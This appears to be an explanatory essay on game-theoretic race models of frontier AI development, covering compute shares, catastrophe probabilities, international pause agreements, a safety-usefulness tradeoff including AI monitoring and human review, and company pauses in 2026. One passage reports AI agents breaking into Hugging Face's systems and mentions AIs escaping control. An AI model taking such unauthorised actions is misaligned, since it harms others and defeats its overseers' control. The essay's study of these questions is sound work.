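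Fudenberg and Koh's results depend on safety advancing at the same rate whatever the firms do. If safety research needed the newest models, or if firms cut it during a pause, slowing down would achieve less and firms would have less reason to do it.

### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how strongly competition speeds up development, using the scenario from Gan's work on dividing compute. Three companies each choose a constant share of compute for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three. A company that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value.

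He asks how much one more month of delay must cut the cumulative hazard before the decision-maker accepts it. If a common rule binds all three companies, the cut must be 0.25 percentage points, enough to compensate for receiving their profits a month later. A company deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so it requires a cut three times as large, or 0.75 points. The month would also reduce its chance of winning the prize, which raises the required cut by another 7.5 points. It therefore refuses the delay unless the hazard falls by at least about 8.3 points, 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

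| Who sets the pace | Compute for capability research | Length of development | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
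| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule maximizes the companies' own joint profits and leaves out everyone else's losses. Even so, the companies do almost no capability research under it, because a 75 percent chance of losing everything hurts their own expected profits.

One company's restraint achieves much less. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find, more hopefully, that rivals should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize, and if the prize is small enough, rivals speed up when one company slows slightly.

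Requiring more safety research without restricting speed also has a limited effect. When the share of compute spent on safety rises from 5 to 25 percent, the three companies race harder and raise capability research to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe is then 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety share.

Gan also finds that publishing all capability findings immediately would slow the companies to the same pace as the common rule. No company could get ahead, and each company's research would advance everyone's systems, so each would bear the full risk it added. In practice, companies fall well short of full, immediate publication, keeping some findings private and releasing others late. Foreign rivals can also use whatever they publish.

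Gan calculates how much companies must care about winning rather than measuring it. He assumes that they put half their compute into capability research, that full speed carries a 75 percent risk, and that the companies know it. Companies that thought the risk was lower would race just as fast for a smaller advantage. If full speed carries a 25 percent risk, the threshold for a racing company falls from 8.3 to 1.7 points a month. Below about 12 percent, the model can't account for the 50 percent share, because companies would put more than half their compute into capability research even without a prize for speed. We therefore can't infer from the speed of the race alone whether companies are gambling with a danger they recognize or don't believe in it.

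### Agreements between countries

A common rule for American companies would still leave foreign competitors free to race. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, the follower gets about 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes.

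While the follower races, a monthly risk ceiling or a lag on research models, both discussed earlier, lowers the leader's own risk but raises global risk. These domestic rules slow the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up and have highly capable systems too. Minimum compute shares for customers and safety spread the delay more evenly across development.

If both countries pause, both face less danger, but each would gain from advancing in secret. An agreement can hold if enough monitoring to deter cheating costs less than either country gains from cooperating. But data centres keep growing during the pause, so with each month a country that cheats could advance faster, leaving the other less time to respond.

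In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. Cooperation requires at least 6.9 months of warning, so the agreement stops being sustainable after 18.9 months.

| Terms of the agreement | How long both countries can sustain it |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
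| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It fails from the start |

The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Gan's example suggests that such a pause would need much cheaper monitoring, faster responses or stronger shared safety commitments than his basic case assumes, though the example isn't a forecast for that plan. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up even sooner, in 4.4 months at the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

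The deadline depends on compute growing throughout the pause and on the agreement's value to each country staying fixed. A treaty that also limited new chips would last longer in this model. If the pause made governments more confident that cooperation worked, they might also pay for more monitoring.

### A limited willingness to pay for safety

Race models help explain how much a company will sacrifice for safety. AI safety researchers use the safety-usefulness tradeoff model to ask what it should buy with that sacrifice. The developer accepts a limited loss of usefulness, such as slower answers or a later release, and chooses the measures that remove the most risk for it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer will give up at most 5 percent of its system's usefulness:

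| Measure | Usefulness lost | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Another AI monitors the system | 1% | 2 points |
| People review its riskiest actions | 3% | 3 points |
| It reasons only in ways people can read | 5% | 3 points |
| Release waits six months | 20% | 8 points |

The developer adopts monitoring and human review, which together remove 5 points of risk and reduce usefulness by 4 percent. The six-month delay would remove more risk than any other measure, but this developer won't consider it. If researchers found a way to keep the system's reasoning readable that reduced usefulness by 1 percent instead of 5, the developer would adopt that too, removing 8 points of risk in total. Persuading the developer to give up 9 percent of usefulness would achieve the same reduction in risk. Under stronger competition, the developer might be willing to give up only 2 percent, and would then adopt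 only the monitoring.

Precautions that take little time or money matter most when a company will accept little delay or expense for safety. A safety researcher at a competitive company may do more good by making a precaution quicker or less expensive than by proving that a more demanding one works better. But no set of such precautions is guaranteed to be enough. If the danger comes mainly from going too fast, a company that will accept little delay or expense may adopt every precaution within those limits and still be very dangerous.

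A larger safety budget isn't always better, because a useful system can itself reduce risk, for example by protecting people from another developer's more dangerous AI. If a developer has already balanced that risk correctly against the risk from its own system, sacrificing more usefulness for safety would increase the overall danger. Safety techniques that sacrifice less usefulness would still help. The case for pushing companies to spend more on safety depends on the belief that they currently give too little weight to the risks their own systems create, as the race models predict.

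The model works best when the people pressing for safety, such as employees who understand the system and can threaten to leave, also choose the measures. A company under pressure from regulators or the public may choose whatever satisfies them, even if it removes little risk. In that case, measures that outsiders can check have an advantage over measures that work only if the company sincerely wants them to.

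### What companies gave up in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The race models predict this behavior when a company could lose the lead by being cautious.

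Many people in the industry asked for a common slowdown instead. In July, according to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of frontier AI companies. It urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for a year or two in which safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI voiced support.

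Bueno de Mesquita points out, in discussing companies' calls for regulation, that a company can sincerely want a rule that slows everyone down while refusing to slow down alone, because it would lose ground to rivals. Critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A sincere wish for a slowdown is hard to tell apart from a wish to protect profits, because a rule that slowed everyone could also preserve the leaders' position. A company also gives up little by supporting a slowdown before anyone imposes one, so its support is weak evidence that it would accept the losses.

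The pauses companies actually made are better evidence. After its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until late August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

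These pauses are hard to reconcile with the suicide region, where danger has no effect on the decision to race. They fit a model in which a company slows down when it bears more of the harm itself. A company whose AI escapes its control can face lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, but it would face none of these after human extinction. The summer pauses were also short and covered only part of each company's work, as we would expect from a limited safety budget. OpenAI's September pause had no fixed end, which suggests a larger budget, at least after a visible failure. We can't infer from these pauses how much a company would give up to prevent a catastrophe if it had seen no warning signs.

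Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need a slowdown, although Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. If Meta considered itself behind, his position fits Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which the follower keeps racing until it catches up. His position also shows the limits of a two-firm model, since the leaders can agree to slow down and still face a third company that doesn't.

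President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, which made a binding limit on the speed of AI development in the United States unlikely for the time being. The White House accord is voluntary and leaves each company free to choose its pace. Gan concludes that the accord could lower risk by improving safety work but would not slow the race. An agreement among the companies to limit research might slow it, but could raise antitrust concerns.

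Amodei and Altman also committed their companies to accept outside evaluators, whether or not others did. This is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, so under the safety-usefulness model we would expect companies to do it first. It could also make a later slowdown easier to sustain, because the evaluators could reveal whether a company was secretly racing. For that to work, rivals would have to learn what the evaluators found and be willing to respond.
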